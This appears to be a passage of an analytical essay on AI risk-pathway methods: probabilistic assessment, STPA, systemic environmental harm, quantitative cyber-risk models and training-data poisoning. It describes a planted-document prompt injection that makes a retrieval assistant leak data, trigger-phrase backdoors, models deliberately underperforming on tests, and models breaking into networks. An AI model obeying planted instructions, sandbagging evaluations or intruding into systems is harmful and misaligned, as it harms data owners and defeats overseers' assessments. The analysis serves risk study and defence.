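- capabilities, such as planning or using software tools;
- domain knowledge in risky fields, such as biology or cybersecurity;
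- affordances, such as access to resources and the way the developer releases the system;
- impact domains, meaning the parts of individual life, society or the biosphere that could suffer.

The categories contain ten groups and about 60 aspects. The assessors imagine each aspect at the highest level plausible for this system, hold everything else constant and look for harms that become possible. They then consider pairs of aspects because, for example, detailed knowledge of hacking matters much more in a system with privileged access to a network.

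They also separate harms that a system causes by doing something well from harms that it causes by doing something badly. The dose calculator that assumes a patient weighs 70 kg belongs to both groups. The model makes a mistake when it repeats the assumption, but the mistake spreads because the model's code is usually good enough for programmers to trust. A tester who only counted bugs would miss why the mistake spreads.

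### Tracing a pathway in both directions

Assessors can trace a pathway forward from an aspect of the system or backward from a harm. Wisakanto and colleagues give an example based on a Microsoft list of ways AI agents fail.

An AI assistant searches a collection of documents before it answers. The source of the risk is the assistant's ability to take in outside documents, which lets an attacker plant one containing hidden instructions. The assistant processes the document and stores it with the others. Later, while handling a routine query, it retrieves the planted text, follows the instructions and sends sensitive data to someone who shouldn't have it. The harm is a breach of confidentiality, in the impact domain of individual privacy and security.

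An assessor working backward from the leak would look for everything that made it possible. The assistant must have had access to the sensitive data, permission to send messages, and a collection that outsiders could add to. The forward account focuses on the planted document, which points to screening documents as a safeguard. Working backward also shows that removing the assistant's permission to send messages would stop this leak even if the screening failed.

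### How a risk grows between steps

Between the steps, assessors apply "propagation operators", named ways for a risk to spread, change or grow. Wisakanto and colleagues list 26. "Accumulation" means small harms adding up to a large one. "Correlation" covers harms that appear only when many copies of a system make the same decision. "Entrainment" occurs when use of a system puts pressure on others to keep using it.

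One of their examples combines several operators. A diagnostic system is slightly biased against a group of patients. The small harms build up, other hospitals adopt similar models that disadvantage the same group, and doctors adapt their practice to the system. This creates a public health problem that no test of a single diagnosis would have revealed.

The operator called "accrual" calculates the probability that an event happens at least once in n days. If the event has a probability p of happening on any one day, and the days are independent, the result is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A chance of 1 in 1,000 per day becomes about 31 per cent over a year.

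Most of the other operators have no formula and serve as prompts for the assessor's imagination. The list mixes causes ("targeted misuse"), effects ("political effect") and ways a risk can grow. Assessors will usually have to rely on expert judgement for steps that pass through society. Wisakanto and colleagues also leave feedback loops largely to future work with network models. An assessor could describe faulty code returning to the next model's training data, but would have to write the loop as a chain and decide where to end it.

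### Scales for severity and likelihood

Assessors then place each scenario on two scales. The severity scale has six levels, with equivalents for deaths, money, jobs, the environment and other kinds of harm.

| Severity level | Deaths | Reference example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or more | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | 20 or more | A plane crash |
| 3 | 700 or more | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
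| 4 | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War |
| 5 | 3.5 million or more | A pandemic worse than Covid-19 |
| 6 | 500 million or more | A third world war |

The boundaries are products of successive Fibonacci numbers, starting with 21. Level 1 ends at about 21 deaths, level 2 at 21 × 34 = 714 and level 3 at 714 × 55 = 39,270. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this fast-growing sequence to reflect how harms can cascade, and did not derive it from data. The row for lost jobs seems to contain a misprint, since it lists 12 million long-term unemployed at level 4 and 15,000 at level 5.

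Most of the nine likelihood bands span a factor of ten. The top band covers probabilities from 1 in 10 to certainty, and a lower one includes a person's chance of being struck by lightning in a given year. A fixed table assigns a risk level from 0 to 9 to each combination of severity and likelihood.

Suppose assessors think there is a 1 in 500 chance that the faulty dose routine will kill 20 or more children within five years. The harm is severity level 2 and its likelihood is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, so the risk level is 4. If a popular new coding tool doubled the chance to 1 in 250, the risk level would still be 4. Broad bands reflect how little the assessors know, but they hide gradual changes that a continuous analysis should detect.

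The method handles uncertainty mainly by having assessors record, for each scenario, their evidence, their assumptions and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, the assessor notes this as partial evidence for one step and explains how closely the test resembles real use. Team members make their estimates separately, compare reasons where the estimates differ widely and keep the highest one they can still justify after discussion. The final report card also shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, so that averaging does not hide the worst scenario. As a result, a system with fifty scenarios at level 5 gets the same headline score as a system with one, although a separate table counts the scenarios.

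It's hard to say how well this works. Wisakanto and colleagues provide an early version of a spreadsheet and report favourable comments from expert reviewers, but they don't provide a complete assessment of a real system. When they compare nine ways of assessing AI, they rate their own "high" on seven of nine criteria. They rate it "low" for enforcing objectivity, which seems right.

### What simpler maps show about where to intervene

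Chin draws a flowchart for each of six catastrophic risks but assigns no probabilities. Chin also classifies each risk on seven dimensions: whether anyone intends the harm, whether the model causes it by succeeding or by failing, whether humans or AIs act, whether one agent or several take part, whether the causal path is linear, whether the harm reaches outsiders, and whether it is a direct or a second-order effect.

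| Risk | Some of its labels | Where the map places interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Intentional, human, linear | Upstream, by limiting what models can do; downstream, by preparing for a pandemic |
| Cyber attacks | Intentional, human or AI, linear | Upstream, by limiting what models can do; downstream, through better defences and damage control |
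| Sudden loss of control | AI, single agent, linear | Mostly upstream, by halting development in time |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional, several agents, non-linear | Mostly downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's economic needs |
| Environmental harm | Unintentional, reaches outsiders, linear | Upstream, through efficient data centres; downstream, through clean energy and carbon removal |
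| Geopolitical conflict | Unintentional, second-order, non-linear | Mostly outside AI, in relations between states |

The maps suggest that developers can do the most about dangerous abilities that few customers need. They can do less about gradual loss of control, because that risk comes from an AI's usefulness at many tasks, which hardly anyone wants to remove. Chin concludes that upstream measures are necessary but not enough, because many of the risks lie outside developers' control.

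However, each map covers only one scenario, and the one for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction. The maps show where somebody could intervene, but not which intervention would prevent the most harm.

### The objection from systems theory

Both methods describe harm mainly as a chain of events. In the early 2000s, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed instead that safety is a property of a whole system, and that accidents happen when the people, organisations and machines in it fail to keep one another within safe limits.

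If that is right, the analysis should start with what the chains have in common rather than with a search for individual chains. In the dose case, a child can be hurt even when every part of the system does what its designers intended. An analyst could list a hundred such chains and still miss the next one. In all of them, nobody with the power to stop a wrong dose learns that the weight is missing. Correcting that would interrupt every one of these chains, including those nobody had imagined.

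The same pressure to save time can weaken code review, testing and the pharmacist's check together, just as a fault in a shared power cable can stop two pumps. The arithmetic may also be wrong, then, if it treats the three checks as separate chances to catch the error.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, cites Leveson for the stronger claim that probability is unknowable. That is close to true for a catastrophe that has never happened, but it goes too far for frequent events such as dosing errors, which a hospital can count. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that other assessors might not reproduce their estimates, but argue that a rough estimate with written reasons is better than an unexamined intuition. This is a good argument for writing down the reasons, but a weaker one for giving a number, because people may quote the number without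 the reasons.

They look for interactions and include social steps, but the interactions they examine are mostly between aspects of a single AI system, such as its planning ability and its access to tools. The relation between a nurse and a pharmacist would appear only if an assessor happened to include it in a scenario.

### Looking for missing control

Leveson and Thomas turned this theory into a procedure called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes its four steps, which would apply to the dose calculator as follows.

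1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, the hazardous states that could lead to them and the boundary within which somebody has control. Here the loss is an injured patient, and the hazard is a dose that doesn't fit the patient's weight.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. A pharmacist can block a dose, and the program shows the pharmacist the dose but not the weight it assumed.
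3. They look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that cause danger when someone gives them, omits them or gives them at the wrong time. The pharmacist might approve a dose when nobody has weighed the child.
4. They work out why a sensible person would do that. The screen looks the same either way, so the pharmacist believes that someone recorded the weight.

The analysts would then require the program to show when it has assumed a weight. They could set this requirement without knowing whether the code came from a model or how often models suggest such code.

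Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three real uses of AI: a Dutch system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system for automatic insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the steps still worked but needed adapting, partly because people disagree about what counts as harm from an image generator, whereas everyone agrees that a plane crash is harmful. They found hazards that built up from several unrelated problems and traced harms to people who could do something about them. The work took time. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months, and for the image generators the team held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

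Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a typical AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They set aside fault trees and event trees because both assume a failed part and a clear initiating event. In companies' published safety frameworks and other public sources, they found several duties with no named owner, including incident reporting and the authority to pause a system. They also found a named role with the power to widen a model's deployment but none with the power to narrow it. When a company changes models, safeguards tuned to the old one can immediately become outdated. Because the analysis relied on public documents, the companies may have owners for these duties that they haven't disclosed.

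STPA has its own weaknesses. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They don't rank their findings because they lack the data, which is sensible but leaves managers with a long, unprioritized list. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites evidence from other industries that STPA finds hazards that less structured methods miss, but adds that no technique is guaranteed to find them all. *Unsafe at any AUC* says it is still unclear how useful the method is for AI, and warns that people may mistake a detailed analysis for proof that a system is safe.

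### Environmental harm as a test

Environmental harm is hard to analyse with any of these methods because it can build up for years without a triggering event. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an assessment from the German Informatics Society, covers both AI's direct use of electricity, water and raw materials and the harms that arise as AI becomes part of the economy and its infrastructure.

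They describe the second kind of harm, which they call systemic, on three levels. Structural conditions, such as concentrated power, weak governance, commercial pressure and opaque technology, make the harms more likely. Amplifying mechanisms then spread them. One is the rebound effect, in which people do more of an activity because efficiency has made it cheaper. The third level is the damage, including depleted resources, lost local knowledge and ecosystems that recover less easily.

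Oil and gas is one of the three case studies. Suppose AI makes oil cheaper to find. Companies drill fields that weren't worth drilling before, the price falls, and people burn more oil. Nobody has made a mistake, and there is no single accident.

Wisakanto and colleagues have terms for most of this, including accumulation, entrainment and environmental effects, but an assessor who scores each system separately can miss the combined harm. Imagine 10,000 AI systems that each cause $1 million of environmental damage a year. Together they cause $10 billion, which is severity level 3, but each one alone falls below the $10 million needed for level 1.

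Chin notes that environmental harm has no single triggering event, yet labels it linear. The label fits the part shown on the map, where data centres use more electricity, power stations burn more fuel and climate change worsens. But it leaves out rebound effects, because more efficient data centres, one of the map's remedies, could make computing cheaper and increase demand enough to cancel out the savings. Schön and colleagues report that Google's emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019 despite gains in efficiency, though this doesn't prove a rebound effect, since demand might have grown anyway.

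An analyst using STPA would look for whoever controls the total amount of oil burned and might find that nobody does. That would be a valuable finding, but the analyst would reach it only by drawing the boundary of the analysis around the whole energy market. Carlucci and colleagues drew theirs around one company to keep the work manageable.

The framework of Schön and colleagues suits slow harms best, but it is also the loosest. They based it on a literature review without a strict protocol, and used six interviews, two for each case study, only as illustration. They give no probabilities or thresholds, so a developer who accepts the framework could still not know when to hold back a model.

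### The cost of starting again

None of these studies measured how long it takes to repeat an analysis after a model changes. The last column of the table is therefore a judgement based on the work each method involves.

| Method | Pathways it represents well | Pathways it represents badly | Work after a model change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | Chains and branches that end in a definite event | Loops, and harms spread thinly over many systems | Heavy |
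| Flowcharts like Chin's | Short chains | Interactions, and anything needing detail | Light |
| STPA | Missing feedback and safeguards that work badly together | Harms that nobody inside the boundary controls | Heavy at first, moderate later |
| The framework of Schön and colleagues | Slow accumulation and rebound effects | Misuse by one person, and harms with a clear trigger | Light |

The light methods take little effort to repeat, mainly because little in them depends on a particular model. Chin's map of a biological attack could stay the same through several generations of models while the danger grew.

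Wisakanto and colleagues advise companies to name someone who will start a new assessment after a major update, a newly discovered exploit or a fixed period, or when a warning measure, such as a model's ability to deceive, rises sharply. If only one of the 60 aspects changes, the assessors need to recheck only that aspect and its 59 pairings. But about half of the aspects are capabilities, and a new model may improve most of them together, so the assessors may have to recheck many of the 1,770 possible pairs. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that a deep assessment may take too long for an urgent decision. The spreadsheet also has shallower settings that compare only the ten groups, which makes 45 pairs.

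Repeating STPA should take less work than doing it the first time, because a new model doesn't usually change who reviews the code or who can stop a release. The analysts can keep the diagram and check whether each safeguard still suits the model. For a provider with frequent releases, it is probably best to keep one diagram up to date and score chains in full only for a few severe risks that end in a clear event, such as a cyber attack. Assessing harms like those from cheaper oil requires adding up the effects of many systems, which a single provider can't do.

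Automation might reduce the resources STPA requires. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool that carries out STPA with language models, on the view that the method's use is limited more by the resources it requires than by its value. The paper also applies STPA to the tool itself and identifies hazards including a tampered description that steers the analysis and guiding rules that change between runs. Changing rules would be especially awkward for a continuous analysis, because a difference between this month's results and last month's might come from the tool rather than the model.

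## Putting numbers on a pathway: AI-assisted cyber attacks

Wisakanto and colleagues use bands so wide that a harm can become twice as likely without getting a higher score. The research group SaferAI instead set out to estimate harm in dollars. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps for turning an AI model's test scores into an estimate of yearly damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the steps to nine kinds of cyber attack. Cyber crime suits the method because most of the damage is financial and there are many past cases.

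AI companies usually test what a model can do and add safeguards when it crosses a threshold. Murray and colleagues object that companies do this without measuring the risk itself, so they can't tell how much the safeguards reduce it. The researchers want companies to be able to say, for example, that they are 90 per cent confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year once a model passes a certain score. The US aviation regulator already sets a numerical limit of this kind, requiring that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

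Below, a "risk model" is the diagram and arithmetic for one kind of attack, and an "AI model" is the system the attackers use.

### Choosing the attacks and splitting them up

The first step is to define scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Existing lists of these give about 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues removed duplicates, unrealistic cases and cases where they expected AI to make little difference. The nine that remained range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. The rest involve data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that flood a service with traffic, ransomware (locking a victim's data and demanding money) and sabotage of infrastructure. Ransomware and sabotage each appear twice, with a small and a large target, to see whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims.

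Because the team left out cases where AI was unlikely to help, the nine cases are not a fair sample of cyber crime. If most of them show an increase in risk, that is partly due to the selection.

In the second step, the team splits each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They break down the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. A tactic becomes a step in the risk model only if failing at it would end the attack.

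Choosing how finely to divide an attack into steps is hard. Experts can estimate small steps more easily, and a benchmark may test them directly. But a detailed list leaves out routes that nobody thought of, while an expert who has seen many break-ins allows for them when estimating how often a given kind of attacker gets in. Two experts may also picture different methods for the same small step, in which case their combined estimate may not describe any real attack.

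The third step goes beyond a flowchart like Chin's by adding numbers for a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. Murray and colleagues took these numbers from police and government reports, security companies and the press, and asked a specialist to review each risk model. The data are poor because criminals don't publicize failed attacks and many victims don't disclose that they were attacked.

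Three of the baseline estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies show how uncertain the figures are. Murray and colleagues put the attackers' chance of getting their software to run at 50 per cent, with a range from 20 to 90. They estimated 70 per cent (25 to 90) for gaining administrator rights and 90 per cent (75 to 95) for collecting the victim's data. For each estimate, they noted that the source material was weak. Attackers would complete all three steps about 4 per cent of the time if every figure were at the bottom of its range, and 77 per cent of the time if every figure were at the top.

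To test the review process, the team replaced these three estimates with false ones of 85, 90 and 25 per cent and sent them to a reviewer along with nine genuine estimates. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the team had warned the reviewer that some figures might be false, and the reviewer said only that the second felt "a little high".

### A small example

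All the figures in this example are invented. The basic formula is:

*yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of passing each step × loss per success*

Suppose 200 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year. An attempt has three steps, shown here with their chances of success: getting into a company's network (20 per cent), taking control of it (50 per cent) and locking the data before anyone intervenes (50 per cent). The chance of passing all three is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so 100 of the 2,000 attempts succeed. If a successful attack costs $200,000 on average, the yearly loss is $20 million.

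Suppose AI raises the chance of getting in from 20 to 30 per cent. The number of successes rises to 150 and the total loss to $30 million. AI may affect the other factors too, and the effects multiply. If it also brought in 20 per cent more groups, let each make 20 per cent more attempts and raised the average loss per success by 20 per cent, the total loss would be about $52 million.

This arithmetic treats the steps as independent. They probably aren't, because a company that is careless about passwords is likely to be careless about backups. Suppose half the targets are weak and half are strong, and the three steps have chances of 30, 80 and 80 per cent against weak targets and 10, 20 and 20 per cent against strong ones. The averages are still 20, 50 and 50 per cent, but the chance that all three steps succeed is about 10 per cent instead of 5, so expected losses roughly double.

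| Assumption | Successful attacks a year | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, no AI | 100 | $20 million |
| Independent steps, AI raises the chance of getting in to 30% | 150 | $30 million |
| Weak and strong targets, no AI | 196 | $39.2 million |
| Weak and strong targets, AI helps only against the strong | 204 | $40.8 million |
| Weak and strong targets, AI helps only against the weak | 324 | $64.8 million |

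In both the last two rows, the average chance of getting in rises from 20 to 30 per cent. Helping attackers into strong networks adds little, because they usually fail at the next step. An analyst who knew only the average uplift could not tell the two cases apart.

Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem by asking for the chance of each step given success at the one before. In the example with weak and strong targets and no AI, well-informed experts would answer about 20, 65 and 75 per cent, which gives roughly the right overall chance of success. But the model leaves out other links. For example, a higher chance of success would probably attract more criminals, which they acknowledge they don't model.

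### From test scores to uplift

The fourth step is to choose risk indicators. Human uplift studies would be more informative than benchmarks, but they are expensive, and each covers one AI model that may soon be out of date. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, and only those on which the best AI models still score well below the maximum.

Murray and colleagues chose two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. When they ran their calculations in October 2025, the best results they used were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which matters most in email fraud.

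In the fifth step, experts link the scores to the factors. They imagine that a task is the hardest one an AI model can solve reliably, meaning more than nine times in ten. They then estimate the probability that a criminal group with full access to that model would complete a given step of the attack. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, so each factor gets a rising series of values.

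The team approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one risk model, ransomware against small companies, which has ten factors and so required 50 estimates from each expert. For each estimate, the experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by experienced forecasters and estimated again on their own, without having to agree. This procedure, called IDEA, is meant to reduce overconfidence. It can take up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model.

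The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but was only 0.08 for one expert.

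### Simulated experts

Nine risk models need thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to play five security specialists with different backgrounds. For each estimate, Claude identified the skills the benchmark task required, gave a range, questioned its reasoning and then settled on a figure. A human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

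The team compared the simulated and human experts on the only risk model both had worked on. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. They also agreed with one another more than the humans did, possibly because the five characters were too similar. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI model, which made no sense given their instructions.

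*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes simulated experts as promising because few people know both AI and the field at risk. It also cites a study that found simulated experts unreliable in some respects, and recommends using them in the same structured procedures as human experts. The simulated estimates for the ransomware model can be checked against the human estimates, but the other eight models have only the simulated experts and one reviewer.

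### Carrying the uncertainty through

The sixth step combines everything in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. The benchmark scores are at the top, with arrows to the factors they inform. If attackers need several techniques to complete a step of the attack, the network multiplies the techniques' chances of success. If either of two techniques is enough and attackers can try both, the chance is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), assuming the two are independent. For example, chances of 10 and 20 per cent give a combined chance of 28 per cent. If trying one technique rules out the other, the network treats them as alternatives.

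Murray and colleagues represent each factor as a curve rather than a single number, and fit the curves to the experts' best guesses and ranges. For quantities such as the loss per attack, they use a curve whose mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. In the invented example, if the lowest loss is $50,000, the most likely $100,000 and the highest $750,000, the mean is $200,000, twice the most likely value.

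A computer then draws a value for every factor, calculates the yearly loss and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo sampling. Each draw uses only one expert's estimates, so if an expert is pessimistic about every step, the calculated loss reflects all of that pessimism. The results show how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, but not how much losses vary by chance from year to year.

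### Estimates for the nine attacks

With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine risk models, with the largest increase in email fraud by amateurs. With an AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the estimates were significantly higher still. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped weak or strong attackers more, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase. They saw no clear sign that ransomware gangs would shift to larger companies, and the evidence on infrastructure was mixed.

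The estimates are very uncertain. For ransomware against small companies, the human experts in some cases estimated an increase more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. If the human experts are right, the estimates from the other eight risk models may also be far too low. The estimate for email fraud is also weaker because the benchmarks behind it don't test deception.

The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where AI seemed to reduce the damage. The simulated experts explained that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. In their published prompts, Murray and colleagues told the simulated experts to allow for AI errors, which may have encouraged this answer.

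Part of the reduction is also an artefact of the simulated experts' ranges, which Murray and colleagues noticed were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. In the invented example, a range of $80,000 to $120,000 would halve the mean loss from $200,000 to $100,000, even though the best guess of the most likely loss stayed at $100,000.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They consider comparisons between attacks and between steps more useful, for instance in deciding what to defend first. This seems reasonable when the differences are large, but an artefact that can turn an increase into a decrease can also change a ranking.

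### When a new test result arrives

Once the experts have linked benchmark tasks to the factors, an analyst can update the estimate just by entering the new AI model's score and running the calculation again. The table continues the invented example with independent steps, assuming that AI affects only the chance of getting in.

| Hardest task the AI model can solve | Chance of getting in | Yearly loss |
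|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $20 million |
| Task 1 | 22% | $22 million |
| Task 2 | 25% | $25 million |
| Task 3 | 30% | $30 million |
| Task 4 | 38% | $38 million |
| Task 5, the hardest | 45% | $45 million |

If last year's AI model solved task 3 and this year's solves task 4, the estimate rises from $30 million to $38 million without another meeting of experts. The table contains no dates, so it remains usable even if AI improves faster than expected, as it already has. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend.

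The other parts of the risk model also go out of date. Ransom payments change from year to year, and much of the baseline data was already two or three years old. Murray and colleagues expect analysts will constantly need to adapt risk models and replace some of them.

A benchmark score is also less stable than the table suggests. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance kept rising as AI models used more computing, with no sign of levelling off. An analyst therefore needs to know how much computing the testers paid for and how much a criminal could afford. If the testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the AI model deliberately performs badly, the estimates from all nine risk models will be too low.

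Once an AI model solves all five tasks, the benchmark is saturated, and the table's estimate stays at $45 million however much more capable later models are. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says that its AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. If Slater is right, the nine risk models were already near the top of their scale in July, seven months after publication.

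Test designers can replace old tasks with harder ones. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze about the OpenAI model of that name, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on the ExploitBench test but only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. A new version makes it possible to compare AI models again, but the experts' estimates refer to the old tasks. The experts would have to start again, and a month of part-time work is a lot for a benchmark that may last less than a year.

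New tests may also break the rule that an AI model able to solve a hard task can solve the easier ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges in one test, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none at the fourth and hardest level. The test therefore isn't saturated, but because the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, an analyst could not simply look up its hardest solved task in a table like the one above.

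### The UK's hardest simulated network

Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that testers build for AI models to attack. They resemble real attacks more closely than puzzles do, because the model has to complete many steps in a row. One of the AI Security Institute's ranges, a small and weakly defended company network, requires 32 steps. According to The Decoder, a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed the institute's other range in 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute.

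The institute then built Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details.

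| AI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The range took five months to build, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to remain useful for much longer than one comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its two successors succeeded every time, so the success rate gave no early warning of the jump and cannot measure the next one. The two successors still differ in time and cost. In a risk model, these differences mainly affect the estimated number of attackers and attempts, since more people can afford to repeat a cheaper attack.

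An analyst could use the success rate as a single estimate for several steps of an attack, but should not set that estimate at 100 per cent. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 78 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The test was also easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

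The testers also switched off the AI models' cyber safeguards, which matches the nine risk models' assumption that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities. Murray and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that determined users can still get round most safeguards, but they suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. In the invented example with independent steps, AI adds $10 million to the yearly loss. If only a fifth of the groups could get unrestricted access, it would add $2 million.

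That share would change over time, because anyone can alter an AI model whose weights are public. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber tests, and later tests showed a smaller gap. It warned that these results could not be used to predict how soon models with public weights would match the most recent advances.

The institute considers that the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's classification of both AI models as "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI applies this label to an AI model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal. This capability threshold does not indicate how many attacks will follow or what they will cost, and companies still have to act without those figures. *AI models crack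 AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

An estimate of $30 million looks more exact than it is. Murray and colleagues reply that numbers make it easier to see where experts disagree and whether they were wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and real losses stay flat, people will know to review the model. The EU's Code lets providers call a risk "moderate" instead, which is hard to prove wrong. Being able to check numbers is a good reason to publish them for other experts to criticise. It does less to support the team's hope that regulators could set limits on expected damage, because a regulator would have to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

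The figures also depend on educated guesses by nine experts, and on Claude's imitation of such experts. Murray and colleagues answer that the nuclear industry relies on expert judgement too, and that experiments can't provide the missing data. Nobody can recruit state spies for a trial, or test an AI model that doesn't exist yet. They concede that human and simulated experts could agree and both be wrong.

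The team therefore wants to publish predictions before uplift studies take place and compare its estimates with data from security companies. One prediction is already specific enough to check. Murray and colleagues expect that once AI models saturate BountyBench, the average attacker will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks that both lock data and threaten to publish it. They think security companies should be able to see this rise, but its cause will be hard to isolate because AI keeps improving while criminals change their methods.

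Defenders also respond, but the risk models leave out most of their response. In the invented example with independent steps, better defences that cut the chance of the last step from 50 to 33 per cent would cancel AI's entire effect. Murray and colleagues argue that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and that analysts can add defences later. That may be right for the first months after a new AI model appears, but over several years, leaving out defenders would probably make the estimates too high.

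Overlooking rare disasters, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. Suppose one successful attack in a thousand shuts down a hospital network or a port and costs $1 billion. With 100 successes a year, this would happen about once a decade, but it would add $100 million to the average yearly loss, five times the original total. Experts who estimate a typical loss can easily overlook such a case. Murray and colleagues agree that their method probably underestimates these risks, and recommend modelling them separately.

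They also acknowledge that choosing scenarios from past attacks can miss new kinds, such as an attack by an AI agent acting on its own, but they thought this acceptable because new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. All nine scenarios assume a human attacker, so the number of attackers in that case, and therefore the estimated loss, would have been zero.

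## Experiments on how flaws in training data travel downstream

The cyber risk models start with a finished AI model in an attacker's hands. A pathway to risk can also start earlier, in the documents a developer collects for training. Researchers have planted flaws in training data and traced them into the trained model, and from there into other models trained on its output.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

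Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text (pretraining) and then use smaller, selected datasets to turn it into an assistant (post-training). In data poisoning, outsiders try to slip harmful documents into the text that developers scrape for pretraining. They often want to create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

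Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the share is what matters. The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Bigger models got more text, from about 12 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

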